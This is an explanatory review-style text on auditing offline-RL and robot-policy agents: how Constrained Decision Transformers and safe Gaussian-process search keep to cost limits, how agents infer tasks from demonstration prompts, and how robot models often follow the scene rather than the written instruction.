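| Clone of the safe episodes | 71.0 | 0.39 | 0.74 |

Adding a cost input to an ordinary Decision Transformer clearly wasn't enough to keep the agent within its limit. The artificial examples mattered most when the target return was high. When Liu and colleagues kept the cost target fixed and raised the target return, the agent trained without these examples incurred more and more cost until it broke the limit, while the full version stayed within it. An auditor who tests a cost limit only with modest target returns would miss this failure.

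The training data were also unusually suitable. The researchers gradually raised the cost limit of the agent that produced the data, then removed some episodes so that no combination of reward and cost dominated.

### Sweeps of the cost target

An auditor can vary the target cost in the same way as the target return and plot the achieved cost against the target. Points above the diagonal are violations, and points far below it suggest that the agent is giving up reward unnecessarily. In Liu and colleagues' sweep, the achieved cost rose with the target, stayed below it, and levelled off when the target exceeded the highest cost in the data.

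In *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) got less reassuring results when they set the target return to the highest in the data. The agent broke the limit in some tasks, was far too cautious in others, and did both in the rest, depending on the target. With a cost limit of 20, its average cost was 2.23 times the limit on Ant-Circle, where a four-legged robot runs in a circle, and 1.12 times on Drone-Circle.

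In Ant-Circle, the same trained agent also behaved less safely under a stricter limit. It incurred a cost of about 32 when the limit was 40 (0.79 times the limit), but about 45 when the limit was 20. A likely reason is that the highest return in the data is even less compatible with a cost of 20 than with a cost of 40.

*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains such failures by extending Brandfonbrener and colleagues' bound to pairs of targets. The formula is the same apart from a constant factor, but α is now the share of recorded episodes that have both the requested return and the requested cost. If that combination is rare, the bound guarantees little, even when each target is common by itself.

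Constrained Decision Transformer's average cost exceeded the limit on 11 of 34 tasks, each tested with three limits. A modified version penalises actions with a high estimated cost, favours those with a high estimated reward, and gives more weight to safe, high-reward episodes. It still exceeded the limit on five tasks, with average costs of up to 2.46 times the limit. These figures average over the three limits, so an agent could break the strictest limit and still pass.

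### Searching for a safe request

If the achieved cost differs from the target in a predictable way, a user can compensate by adjusting the target. Wachi and colleagues' method, Provably Lifetime Safe RL, trains a Constrained Decision Transformer and then searches for the pair of reward and cost targets that earns the most reward while keeping the achieved cost within the real limit. Each trial requires running the agent, so a badly chosen pair could cause harm.

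The method predicts the results of untried pairs with *Gaussian processes*. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. It treats the function's values at any set of inputs as jointly normal, and a *kernel* determines how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated. Each measurement therefore also provides information about nearby inputs. For a target pair z, after measurements y at other pairs, the predicted mean and variance are

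μ(z) = kᵀ(K + ν²I)⁻¹y

σ²(z) = k(z, z) − kᵀ(K + ν²I)⁻¹k

Here k(z, z) is the variance at z before any measurement, and the vector k contains the covariances between z and the measured pairs. K contains the covariances among the measured pairs, ν² is the measurement noise variance, and I is the identity matrix. With a common kernel and a length scale of 5, a precise measurement reduces the standard deviation by about a fifth at a distance of 5 and has almost no effect at a distance of 20.

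The search uses one Gaussian process for the achieved reward and another for the achieved cost:

1. The user lists a finite grid of target pairs and supplies at least one that is known to be safe. For Ant-Run, in which the same four-legged robot runs along a corridor, Wachi and colleagues started with target returns of 700 to 750 and target costs of 0 to 5.
2. The program runs the agent for 20 episodes with a chosen pair, averages the reward and the cost, and updates both models.
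3. It computes an upper bound on the cost of each pair, u(z) = μ(z) + ασ(z), and keeps any lower bound from an earlier round.
4. It adds a new pair z′ to the safe set if some pair z in the set satisfies u(z) + L × d(z, z′) ≤ b. Here b is the limit, d is the distance between the pairs, and L is the fastest rate at which the cost can change with distance.
5. Among the safe pairs that might help to enlarge the set, it tries the one whose cost is most uncertain. This continues until the remaining uncertainty is small.
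6. It then looks for reward, always trying the safe pair with the highest upper bound on its reward, and finally keeps the pair it has settled on.

For example, if the limit is 20, u(z) is 14 and L is 0.5, every pair within a distance of 12 counts as safe. The multiplier α is

α = √(2 ln(|Z| j² π² / 6Δ))

where |Z| is the number of pairs in the grid, j is the number of the round and Δ is the probability of failure that the user accepts. With 1,000 pairs and a Δ of 5%, α is 4.6 in the first round and 5.5 in the tenth, so the program requires a wide margin.

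### The guarantee and its assumptions

Wachi and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − Δ, the expected cost of every pair the program tries is within the limit. This covers the whole search, and the training before it carries no risk because the agent doesn't act. The proof needs the following:

- The starting pair really is safe.
- The achieved cost varies with the targets like a function drawn from the chosen Gaussian process.
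- The measurement noise is independent and normal, with a known variance.
- L is at least as large as the true rate of change.

A separate theorem supports the second assumption. For a target pair z and n recorded episodes of H steps, it says that

achieved pair = z + (H²/√n) × F(z) + a small bias

where F is drawn from a Gaussian process and is smooth under suitable conditions. A further error becomes negligible as n grows. This result has assumptions of its own:

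- The environment is nearly deterministic, though rewards and costs may vary slightly.
- The requested pair has a positive probability density in the data at the start of the episode.
- This density is bounded throughout the episode and changes little between neighbouring pairs.
- The behaviour policy chose its actions without regard to past rewards and costs, except as far as the states and actions reflect them.
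- The network can closely represent the true conditional action probabilities.
- Training has a single best solution, around which the estimation errors become normal as the data grow.

The theorem makes a Gaussian process a reasonable choice, but it doesn't supply the right kernel for a particular agent.

A third theorem shows that, after enough measurements, the search finds a pair of targets whose expected reward is within a chosen tolerance of the best it can safely reach. Wachi and colleagues point out that these targets are near-optimal only for the trained network, and a different policy might do much better.

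### Results on nine tasks

The next table compares the usual targets (the highest return in the data and the real cost limit) with those found by the search. The cost limit is 20, and costs are again given as multiples of it. A reward of 1 matches the best episode in the data.

| Task | Reward, usual targets | Cost, usual targets | Reward, after search | Cost, after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
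| Ant-Run | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Ant-Circle | 0.47 | 2.23 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Car-Circle | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Drone-Run | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.60 | 1.12 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Ant-Velocity | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Walker2d-Velocity | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| HalfCheetah-Velocity | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Hopper-Velocity | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.42 |

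The search was the only one of seven methods to keep the average cost within the limit on every task. It did so again with a limit of 40, without retraining the network. The closest competitor at a limit of 20, a value-based method called CPQ, exceeded the limit only on Hopper-Velocity but earned little or no reward on all but one task.

Acting safely reduced the agent's reward by 0.06, or about an eighth, on Ant-Circle and by 0.01 on three other tasks. The reward rose on the remaining five, most of all on Hopper-Velocity, where the usual targets had made the agent needlessly cautious.

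### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee limits the average cost, not the cost of each run. An agent that incurs no cost in half its runs and 40 in the other half satisfies a limit of 20.

It also applies only to the task in which the search took place. A new floor surface or starting position could change the relationship between targets and costs, and the search would have to begin again. It doesn't cover harm that the cost signal fails to record, either. In the velocity tasks, for instance, the agent incurs a cost only for moving too fast.

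Within the tested task, the probability 1 − Δ is only as reliable as the statistical model. Wachi and colleagues set the length scales and variances by hand and set L to zero. With L at zero, the rule in step 4 would classify the whole grid as safe from a single safe pair, so the program presumably checks each pair's own upper bound instead. That check can still be valid, but safety then depends entirely on the Gaussian process being right.

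*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) found similar weaknesses in SafeOpt, the family of algorithms on which this search is based. Most implementations replace α with a constant such as 2, which voids the guarantee. In simple numerical tests, such shortcuts led to significant violations of the bounds. The usual proofs for SafeOpt also require a limit on the function's complexity that engineers currently can't work out from what they know about a machine. The proof for Provably Lifetime Safe RL avoids that requirement by assuming a correct Gaussian process, which is also hard to verify. The safety of Fiedler and colleagues' alternative depends only on bounded noise and a known L, the constant that Wachi and colleagues set to zero.

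Wachi and colleagues accept that a few deployments may be unsafe, because the guarantee is probabilistic and an accurate model isn't always feasible. In their experiments, the search occasionally broke the limit, then quickly returned to safe targets.

The search is also incomplete for an auditor, because it deliberately avoids pairs that might be unsafe. It finds one acceptable setting and leaves the agent's behaviour at the dangerous settings unexplored. An auditor with a good simulator could instead search for the pair with the highest cost.

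### Limits that change after training

Another way to handle a new limit is to switch between several trained policies. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that one version of this method was safe on 34 of 38 tasks. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found it safe on five of seven tasks in a comparison with a strict limit of 10. *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles limits that change during an episode by giving parts of the episode their own limits.

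Several limits at once are harder to keep to, because an agent may have seen each value in training but never the combination. *CORMA* (Ni, You and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated robots with up to three limits, one on collisions or leaving an area, one on moving too fast and one on moving too slowly. A version of Constrained Decision Transformer with several cost inputs broke at least one limit, on average, in each of the eight tasks with three limits.

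CORMA sets the target return itself instead of asking the user for one. For each limit, a separate network predicts a realistic return, and another network sets the weight of each prediction. CORMA multiplies the weighted predictions and draws a target from the result. When the weights are equal, the prediction with the smaller standard deviation has more influence, whether or not it is more cautious. For example, if one network predicts 100 with a standard deviation of 10 and another predicts 60 with a standard deviation of 5, the combined prediction centres on 68.

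Ni and colleagues report that CORMA's average costs stayed within every limit on all ten of their tasks. On Drone-Circle, they also tried combinations of limits increasingly far from those in training. CORMA kept within each limit, while the other methods exceeded them by growing amounts. This is the most direct test so far of changing several limits at once, but it covers only one task. Unlike Wachi and colleagues' search, CORMA has no guarantee of staying safe while someone tries out new limits.

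## How does an agent infer its task from a demonstration?

A target return or a cost limit specifies how well an agent should do a task, but not which task to do. An agent trained on many tasks can infer the task from a demonstration prompt placed before the current episode. It learns to do this through ordinary training on recorded actions, not through a programmed rule, because a network that can identify the task predicts the next action more accurately.

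### Task inference as a weighted mixture

Suppose the training data cover several tasks, and let πₖ be the policy that produced the records for task k. A network that fits the data perfectly predicts

π(a | h, p) = Σₖ P(k | h, p) × πₖ(a | h)

where p is the prompt and h is the history of the current episode. The agent's action probabilities are therefore an average of the tasks' policies, each weighted by how probable that task is given everything in the input.

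The weights follow from Bayes' rule. With two tasks, the odds start at the ratio of their frequencies in the training data, and each step of the prompt multiplies them by how many times more probable that step is under the first task than under the second. If the tasks are equally common and every step is 3 times as probable under the first, four steps give odds of 3⁴ = 81 to 1, or about 99% confidence. If every step is only 1.05 times as probable, four steps give about 55%, and it takes 95 steps to reach 99%. A short prompt can therefore distinguish tasks that look very different, such as running forward and running backward, but not tasks that look almost the same.

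The starting odds also matter. If the first task makes up only 1% of the training data, the same four steps at 3 to 1 give it odds of 81 to 99, or a 45% probability. An auditor looking for a rare behaviour may therefore need a longer or more distinctive prompt than one looking for a common behaviour.

When an agent is uncertain about its task, its behavior depends on how it produces actions. Gato samples from its predicted probabilities, so it may start on either task. A network trained with squared error predicts the average action. If it assigns a 55% probability to pushing forward with a force of 1 and 45% to pushing backward with the same force, it pushes forward with a force of 0.1, which neither demonstrator would have done.

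The formula also shows that a demonstration can raise the weight of a policy the network has learned, but can't add a new one. To perform an unfamiliar task, the network has to generalise from the tasks it was trained on, for example by running at a speed between two from its training.

### Gato's prompts

Gato needs prompts because many of its tasks share the same body, observation format and set of actions, and nothing else in the input identifies the task. Reed and colleagues added a prompt to 25% of the training sequences, taken from an episode in which the same specialist agent performed the same task. Half of these prompts came from the end of an episode, so in many tasks they showed the goal. The others came from random points in the episode.

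In the control tests, the default prompt was the first 1,024 tokens of a successful demonstration, which fills the network's window. With camera images, those tokens cover only a few steps, which may not show the goal in a long episode. The current episode also gradually pushes the demonstration out of the window, although a form of memory that Reed and colleagues added at run time may preserve some of it.

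"A Generalist Agent" reports that in early tests on new environments, prompting Gato with a demonstration brought no significant improvement over running it without a prompt. The paper attributes this to Gato's short context window, which can't hold enough of a demonstration, and describes fine-tuning the network on new tasks instead. A longer window might not have been enough, since the network may not have learned any policy close to the one in the demonstration.

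Three quarters of Gato's training sequences had no prompt, so an auditor can remove the prompt without giving the network an unfamiliar kind of input. This isn't true of every agent that takes demonstrations.

### Prompt Decision Transformer

Xu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Prompting Decision Transformer for Few-Shot Policy Generalization*, got much better results on new tasks by choosing tasks that closely resemble each other. Their agent, Prompt-DT, is a small Decision Transformer that receives a prompt followed by the last 20 steps of the current episode. The prompt is one or more short segments of recorded episodes, usually 15 steps or fewer in total, and each step includes a return-to-go, a state and an action. During training, every sequence gets a prompt from its own task.

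The tasks come in families. In Cheetah-vel, a simulated cheetah has to run at a given speed, and the researchers trained the agent on 35 speeds and tested it on five others. In Ant-dir, a four-legged robot has to run in a given direction, with 45 directions for training and five for testing. Cheetah-dir has only two tasks, running forward and running backward, and the agent trains on both, so it doesn't test generalisation to new tasks.

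In *Hierarchical Prompt Decision Transformer*, Wang, Wang and Qi (2024) later ran Prompt-DT on seven families and compared its returns with those of the demonstrations. In Cheetah-vel, the reward is a penalty for missing the target speed, so the best possible return is 0.

| Family | What differs between tasks | Demonstrations | Prompt-DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah-vel | Target speed | −23.5 | −37.9 |
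| Cheetah-dir | Forward or backward | 900.4 | 933.2 |
| Ant-dir | Direction | 351.5 | 375.6 |
| Hopper | Physical properties | 419.9 | 328.5 |
| Walker | Physical properties | 438.9 | 347.4 |
| Reach (robot arm) | Target position | 4,832.8 | 4,827.2 |
| Pick and place (robot arm) | Object and target positions | 535.7 | 497.5 |

The agent performed as well as the demonstrations or slightly better when the tasks differed in direction, but about a fifth worse when the tasks differed in physical properties. A few steps of a demonstration probably show where a robot is going more clearly than how its body responds to force.

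Longer prompts helped little. As the prompt grew from 2 steps to 40, the return of Xu and colleagues' agent stayed at about 926 in Cheetah-dir and improved from −45.3 to −34.4 in Cheetah-vel. In Ant-dir it fell from 409.8 to 323.8, possibly because the longer prompts included poor episodes. These results fit the mixture account if a couple of steps are enough to identify the task.

The target return mattered less than the prompt in four of the five families that Xu and colleagues tested. In these, a version of the agent without returns-to-go in its history performed about as well as the full agent, while a version with returns but no prompt did much worse. The agent needed both the prompt and the returns in the fifth family, Dial, in which a robot arm reaches for a number on a keypad.

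### Expert, medium and random prompts

Xu and colleagues also varied the skill shown in the prompt. They took Cheetah-vel episodes from the end, middle and beginning of another agent's training, and called them expert, medium and random. They trained a separate Prompt-DT on each kind of data and tested each one with prompts of all three kinds.

- The agent trained on expert data did well with expert and medium prompts and badly with random ones.
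- The agent trained on medium data did much worse with random prompts and slightly better with expert ones.
- The agent trained on random data didn't improve when it got a better prompt.

They conclude that the agent tries to match the quality of its prompt. The target return in this family was 0, which means perfect performance, so the random prompts conflicted with the target, and the prompt had the stronger effect. But we can't tell from the return alone whether the agent was copying clumsy movements or running competently at the wrong speed, since a cheetah that has barely learned to move may look like one with a low target speed.

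The agent trained on random data may have largely ignored the prompt for two reasons. Xu and colleagues suggest that the episodes for different target speeds visited much the same states, which made the prompt less informative. In the mixture, each step would then carry evidence of close to 1 to 1. The second possible reason is that the policies would be nearly identical, so even certainty about the task would hardly change the actions. *A Minimalist Prompt for Zero-Shot Policy Learning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence for this second explanation. Given the exact target speed as a number, an agent trained on random data still scored only 17 on a scale where an expert scores 100, while one trained on expert data scored 92. Identifying the task was therefore not the main obstacle.

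*Prompt Tuning with Diffusion for Few-Shot Pre-trained Policy Generalization* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives returns for Prompt-DT with random and expert prompts in four families. The last column shows a separate model that never received prompts. The Reach returns are on a different scale from those in the table above.

| Family | Random prompt | Expert prompt | Model without prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
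| Cheetah-dir | 935.3 | 934.6 | −46.2 |
| Cheetah-vel | −127.7 | −43.5 | −146.6 |
| Ant-dir | 278.7 | 420.2 | 110.5 |
| Reach | 457.2 | 469.8 | 264.1 |

The third column for Cheetah-dir suggests that the prompt is essential. The model without prompts earned about zero, as one would expect if it averaged the actions for running forward and backward. An auditor who compared only the first two columns might conclude that the prompt has no effect, because a random prompt apparently shows the direction as well as an expert one does, and the network can already run.

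In another test, Hu and colleagues trained Prompt-DT on eight directions in Ant-dir and tested it on three outside that range. It scored 526.0 with expert prompts and 52.7 without a prompt. The gap may exaggerate how much information the prompt carries, because Prompt-DT always has a prompt during training, and removing it gives the network a kind of input it was not trained on.

### Which part of a demonstration matters

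A demonstration shows both what to do and how to do it. Song and colleagues separated the two by replacing the demonstration with a *task parameter*, a short list of numbers that gives only the target speed, direction or position. They trained one agent with task parameters, one with expert demonstrations and one with neither. They then tested all three on tasks held out from training, using a scale on which 100 matches an expert's performance.

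| Family | Task parameter | Demonstration | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 92.6 | 82.5 | 51.6 |
| Reach | 98.3 | 96.2 | 63.4 |
| Push | 142.4 | 132.9 | 113.4 |
| Ant-dir | 90.0 | 89.0 | 37.6 |
| Cheetah-vel | 92.3 | 91.6 | 48.7 |

Agents given the task parameter scored at least as well as agents given the demonstration in all five families, though some of the differences are smaller than the spread between training runs. Song and colleagues infer that Decision Transformer uses a demonstration to recover the task parameter. Equal scores are consistent with this but don't prove it, because two agents can reach the same score by using different information.

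The demonstration scored higher than the task parameter on the ML10 benchmark, 63.1 against 57.9. ML10 combines ten skills, such as closing a drawer and pressing a button. The task parameter gave only the target position, so the agent had to work out the skill from the scene, whereas a demonstration shows the skill directly. Song and colleagues tested new positions for skills the agent had practised. ML10 normally tests skills absent from training, and Xu and colleagues report that Prompt-DT failed to generalise on it.

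Wang and colleagues studied the same question by giving their agent two inputs drawn from the demonstration. Their agent receives a summary of the whole demonstration, which stays the same throughout the episode. At each step, it also receives the three demonstration steps most similar to its current situation. They then trained versions of the agent that received only one of these inputs.

| Version | Cheetah-dir | Cheetah-vel | Pick and place |
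|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs | 959.4 | −26.7 | 569.5 |
| No summary | 680.8 | −33.0 | 568.0 |
| No similar steps | 950.0 | −47.8 | 499.0 |

In Cheetah-dir, the agent mostly needs to know which way to run, and the summary provides this. In the other two families, the step-by-step guidance mattered more. Wang and colleagues also report that the version without a summary earned less than −1,000 when the task was to run forward. This is hard to reconcile with an average of 680.8 over both directions, so the two figures may come from different runs. But a return of −1,000 is about what a skilled runner would earn by going the wrong way. An agent that infers the wrong task can still perform it competently, which may be more dangerous than failing at everything.

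If the network uses a demonstration mainly to infer one number, an auditor can vary that number across a range, as with a target return. For Cheetah-vel, the auditor could supply demonstrations at many speeds and plot the speed the agent reaches against the speed demonstrated.

### When an agent treats its own actions as evidence

The history h in the mixture formula includes earlier actions. In the training data, a demonstrator who knew the task chose these actions, so they were good evidence of the task. At run time the agent chooses them, and it may be guessing, but it still treats them as evidence of the task. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this error *self-delusion*.

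In one example, there are two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A network trained on the expert's records, but not told where the prize is, opens each box half the time. Once it has chosen a box, it predicts a prize with certainty because a prize followed every choice in the records, even though the correct probability is still one half.

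With repeated choices, the error affects behaviour. Suppose there are five slot machines. The best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. An agent that imitates the expert tries machine 3 and wins nothing:

1. The expert would be six times as likely to choose machine 3 if it were the best one.
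2. Winning nothing is a third as likely if machine 3 is the best one.
3. Together these give odds of 2 to 1 in favour of machine 3 over each other machine, and its probability of being the best rises from 20% to 33%.

The agent is now more likely to play machine 3 again, although it has just lost on it. The correct calculation leaves out the first step, because the agent's own choice wasn't based on any knowledge. The probability then falls to 8%. In general,

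P(k | history) ∝ P(k) × the probability of each observation under task k

without any factor for the agent's own actions. Ortega and colleagues describe this as treating actions as interventions. They show three runs of 20 rounds for each method. With the ordinary calculation, two of the three agents settled on a wrong machine. With the corrected one, all three ended up playing mostly the best machine.

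A larger network or more data doesn't remove the problem, because the network is trained to predict what the expert will do next, and the ordinary calculation is correct for that prediction. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the agent act during training while an expert says what they would have done at each point. This requires an expert to be available throughout training. Doing the same with only recorded demonstrations was an open problem when Ortega and colleagues wrote.

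They argue that choosing a target return can create a similar error, because the network treats the number as evidence about the hidden situation even though the user typed it in.

An agent's own actions have little effect on which task it infers when the observations already reveal the task. A clear demonstration also reduces this effect, and Reed and colleagues give this as a reason for prompting Gato with one. Suppose the prompt gives odds of 81 to 1 for one task, and the agent then happens to take an action that favours the other by 3 to 1. The odds fall to 27 to 1, so the first task still has a probability of 96%. If the prompt gives the first task a probability of only 55%, an action that favours it by 3 to 1 would raise that to 79%, and more such actions would soon make it nearly certain. The agent can therefore commit to different tasks in two runs with the same weak prompt because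 of one early random choice. An auditor should repeat such runs many times and count how often each behaviour appears.

### Retrieving the relevant part of a demonstration

Retrieval is one way around the short context window. *REGENT* (Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues, 2024) stores the demonstrations separately and, at every step, retrieves the 19 recorded states closest to the current one. The network receives those states with their rewards and actions, followed by the current state.

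Sridhar and colleagues first tested an even simpler method with no trained policy. It finds the closest state in the demonstrations and repeats the action recorded there. On environments absent from training, this method performed as well as or better than JAT, a 193-million-parameter open-source reproduction of Gato. JAT couldn't adapt to most of these environments, even though it was trained on several times more data than REGENT.

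REGENT combines the copied action with the prediction of a transformer:

π = e^(−10d) × copied action + (1 − e^(−10d)) × network's prediction

Here d is the distance to the closest recorded state, on a scale from 0 to 1. When d is 0, the agent copies the demonstration. The weight on copying falls to 37% when d is 0.1 and to less than 1% when d is 0.5.

REGENT consistently did better than copying alone. It also beat JAT on unseen Atari games and robot-arm tasks, even after the researchers had fine-tuned JAT on demonstrations of them. The Atari tests sometimes repeated the previous action at random, so the agent couldn't succeed just by replaying a recording. But without the copied action in its formula, REGENT did no better than a random agent in new environments, so much of its ability to adapt comes from the built-in copying rule. It also struggled with much longer games and with robot bodies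 it hadn't encountered in training.

Sridhar and colleagues prove a bound on how far REGENT can fall short of the expert in tasks with a fixed set of actions:

shortfall ≤ min(H, H² × (1 − e^(−10D)))

H is the number of steps in an episode, and D is the distance from the demonstrations to the state they cover worst. More demonstrations can reduce D. But with 100 steps, the bound improves on the trivial limit of H only if D is below about 0.001, which requires demonstrations very close to every possible state.

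For an auditor, the store of demonstrations is as much a part of such an agent as its weights, because an operator can give the agent new behaviour by adding a few recordings. An audit with one store therefore provides little evidence about how the agent will behave with another. However, the auditor can see which recorded steps the agent retrieved before each action, which makes unwanted behaviour easier to trace.

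How an agent uses its context can also change during training. Sridhar and colleagues stopped after one pass through the data because further training made REGENT worse at learning from demonstrations. A test of how an agent responds to prompts should therefore use the same weights that the operator will deploy.

### Agents that improve within the context

In the methods described so far, the prompt shows the agent what to do. Algorithm Distillation (Laskin et al., 2022) instead trains a transformer on another agent's learning history. Each training sequence covers many episodes, from early failures to later successes, so the transformer has to model how that agent improves in order to predict its next action. At run time, the transformer's own earlier attempts serve as the prompt, and it can improve from one episode to the next without any change to its weights.

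A record of poor play leads Prompt-DT to play poorly, but it can lead an agent trained on learning histories, such as Algorithm Distillation, to play better. A test that clears the context after every episode would show only that agent's beginner-level play. Sridhar and colleagues note that Algorithm Distillation, like Prompt-DT, adapts to new goals within one environment and can't handle new visuals, controls or game rules.

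It is possible to prove that a transformer can carry out this kind of learning. Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, construct weights for a simplified attention layer that exactly perform an update from SARSA, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm:

new w = w + (α/n) × Σ (r + γ wᵀφ′ − wᵀφ) φ

The vector φ describes a state and action, and φ′ describes the next pair. The product wᵀφ estimates the future reward, γ discounts later rewards, α sets the size of the update and n is the number of steps in the input. Suppose the estimate is 0.4 for one pair and 0.2 for the next, the reward is 1 and γ is 0.9. The bracket is then 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.78. Because this is positive, the step went better than expected, and the algorithm raises its estimate for the first pair.

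Liang and Lai also prove that training finds such weights if it starts close enough to them and the training problems are varied enough. In their experiments on small random problems, trained networks recovered the predicted structure and learned good policies for problems they had not seen. They trained the network directly to reproduce SARSA's updates, and a surrounding program uses each update to choose actions and collect the next trajectory. Gato and Prompt-DT learned from recorded actions instead, so the proof that attention layers can compute these updates doesn't show that either agent does so.

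### Tests that show which input the agent uses

An auditor can find out what an agent takes from its prompt by changing one thing at a time, as in a sweep of target returns:

1. **Swap the task.** Replace the demonstration with an equally skilled one of a different task. If the behaviour follows, the agent is using the prompt to identify its task.
2. **Change the skill.** Use a clumsy demonstration of the same task. In Hu and colleagues' results, this hardly mattered in Cheetah-dir but was very costly in Cheetah-vel.
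3. **Shorten the prompt.** Go down to one or two steps before removing it altogether, and check whether training included sequences without a prompt.
4. **Contradict it.** Pair an expert demonstration with a low target return, or change only the returns-to-go inside the prompt and leave the movements as they were.

A prompt that joins steps from two tasks can also show whether the position of the steps affects the agent. If two steps each favour one task by 3 to 1 and two each favour the other by 3 to 1, the mixture formula predicts even odds. An agent that always does the task favoured by the last steps is responding to their position as well as their content.

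As with target returns, these tests need measurements of the behaviour itself, such as speed or direction. If the behaviour stays the same after a swap, the network may be ignoring the prompt, but the agent may also have inferred the task from the scene, or the training data may have contained nearly the same behaviour for both tasks. Starting the agent in a situation that occurs in both tasks but where the demonstrators acted differently rules out the last two explanations.

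## How far do instructions determine what robot models do?

A vision-language-action model receives a written instruction and camera images, and in many tests the images have influenced the robot's actions more than the instruction has. Some models perform the usual task for a scene even when the instruction is blank, is meaningless or names a different task. This depends largely on whether the training data include different tasks in the same scene.

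### From RT-1 to Gemini Robotics 2.5

Google's RT-1 (2022) and RT-2 (2023) were early transformers that controlled real robots from written instructions. OpenVLA (2024) is an open-source model that, like RT-2, outputs actions as tokens. Physical Intelligence released π0 in October 2024 and published its weights about three months later. π0 uses *flow matching*, which refines random numbers over several steps into a smooth movement. Most of the tests below use OpenVLA, π0 or closely related models.

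Current models are more capable. Ai and colleagues report that Physical Intelligence's π0.7, from April 2026, often succeeds in over 90% of attempts at tasks it was trained on and 60–80% of attempts at new ones. Since October, customers in a beta programme have been able to fine-tune the company's latest models on their own data. In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presented Google DeepMind's most capable model of this kind. Infobae reports that a humanoid robot running this model on Mercedes-Benz production lines took metal brackets from bins and placed them in trays in the order each car needed, with 96% success.

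Such success rates don't show whether a robot follows its instructions. On a production line the same scene nearly always comes with the same task, so a robot that ignored its instructions might succeed just as often.

### Rewording, removing and replacing the instruction

Most tests of this question build on LIBERO, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) describes LIBERO's four suites of tasks. The Spatial suite varies the layout, the Object suite varies the objects, and the Goal suite keeps both fixed and varies only the goal. The Long suite combines all three in tasks with several stages.

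As Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out, the standard LIBERO test reuses the instructions, objects and goals from training and only shifts the starting positions slightly. A model can therefore score over 90% by memorising what to do in each scene. Changing the instruction can reveal this, but some changes are more informative than others:

| Change to the instruction | Robot that follows the words | Robot that follows the scene |
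|---|---|---|
| Reword it | Does the same task | Does the same task |
| Remove it | Has to guess | Does the usual task |
| Ask for a different task | Does the new task | Does the usual task |

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried all three in *LIBERO-Plus*. They first tested ten open models on seven kinds of change, applied one at a time. The benchmark has 10,030 variants, of which 1,537 reword the instruction without changing the task, according to *DIVA* (2026). The table shows success rates in percent for five of the models.

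| Model | No change | Reworded instruction | Moved camera | Different starting pose | Moved or extra objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 26.8 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 81.5 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 77.1 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 61.0 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 70.4 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 63.3 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 71.8 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 34.3 |

Across all ten models, rewording the instruction lowered the success rate by 25 points on average, compared with 62 for moving the camera and 60 for changing the robot's starting pose. By itself, the smaller drop for rewording could mean either that the models understand language well or that they hardly use it.

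Fei and colleagues therefore removed the instruction altogether. OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, did about as well as before on the Object suite and did much worse only on the Long suite. This is puzzling for the Goal suite, where several tasks share the same objects and layout. Without an instruction, a model should have to guess the task, unless small differences between the scenes reveal it.

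In the third test, Fei and colleagues asked for a different object in the same scene, for example the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero. Robots that reached for the new object and missed would also have failed, so the researchers examined individual runs and found that the robots tended to carry out the original task.

Fei and colleagues' conclusion that models tend to ignore instructions completely is too strong as a general claim. In their own results, rewording the instructions lowered OpenVLA's score by 50 points, which would not have happened if the model ignored the words. The words clearly affected OpenVLA's actions, but not in a way that helped it recognise the same request phrased differently.

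Zhou and colleagues found similar behaviour with OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, the successor to π0. Success rates above 90% fell to nearly zero when they moved the objects or changed the task, even though the new tasks used only elements from training. In one test, the robot was told to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket, and it still picked up the bottle when they replaced the instruction with "xxx" or random letters.

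### What the robot takes from the scene

A model that relies on the scene doesn't necessarily recognise the objects in it. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the salad dressing with a can of alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup, and it closed its gripper on air when they left the place empty. Moving the object by more than 0.2 units in the simulator reduced the success of OpenVLA and π0 to zero, and π0.5 failed beyond about 0.4 units. In these cases, the robot seems to have learned where to reach in a familiar scene.

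Fei and colleagues also found that several models, including π0, did only slightly worse when the scene contained extra objects, but much worse when the target was in a new place.

They also blacked out the camera images, to compare with removing the instruction. Success fell almost to zero when every image was black, although the models could often succeed without the instruction. When only the outside camera was blacked out, three models that also had a wrist camera still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of runs.

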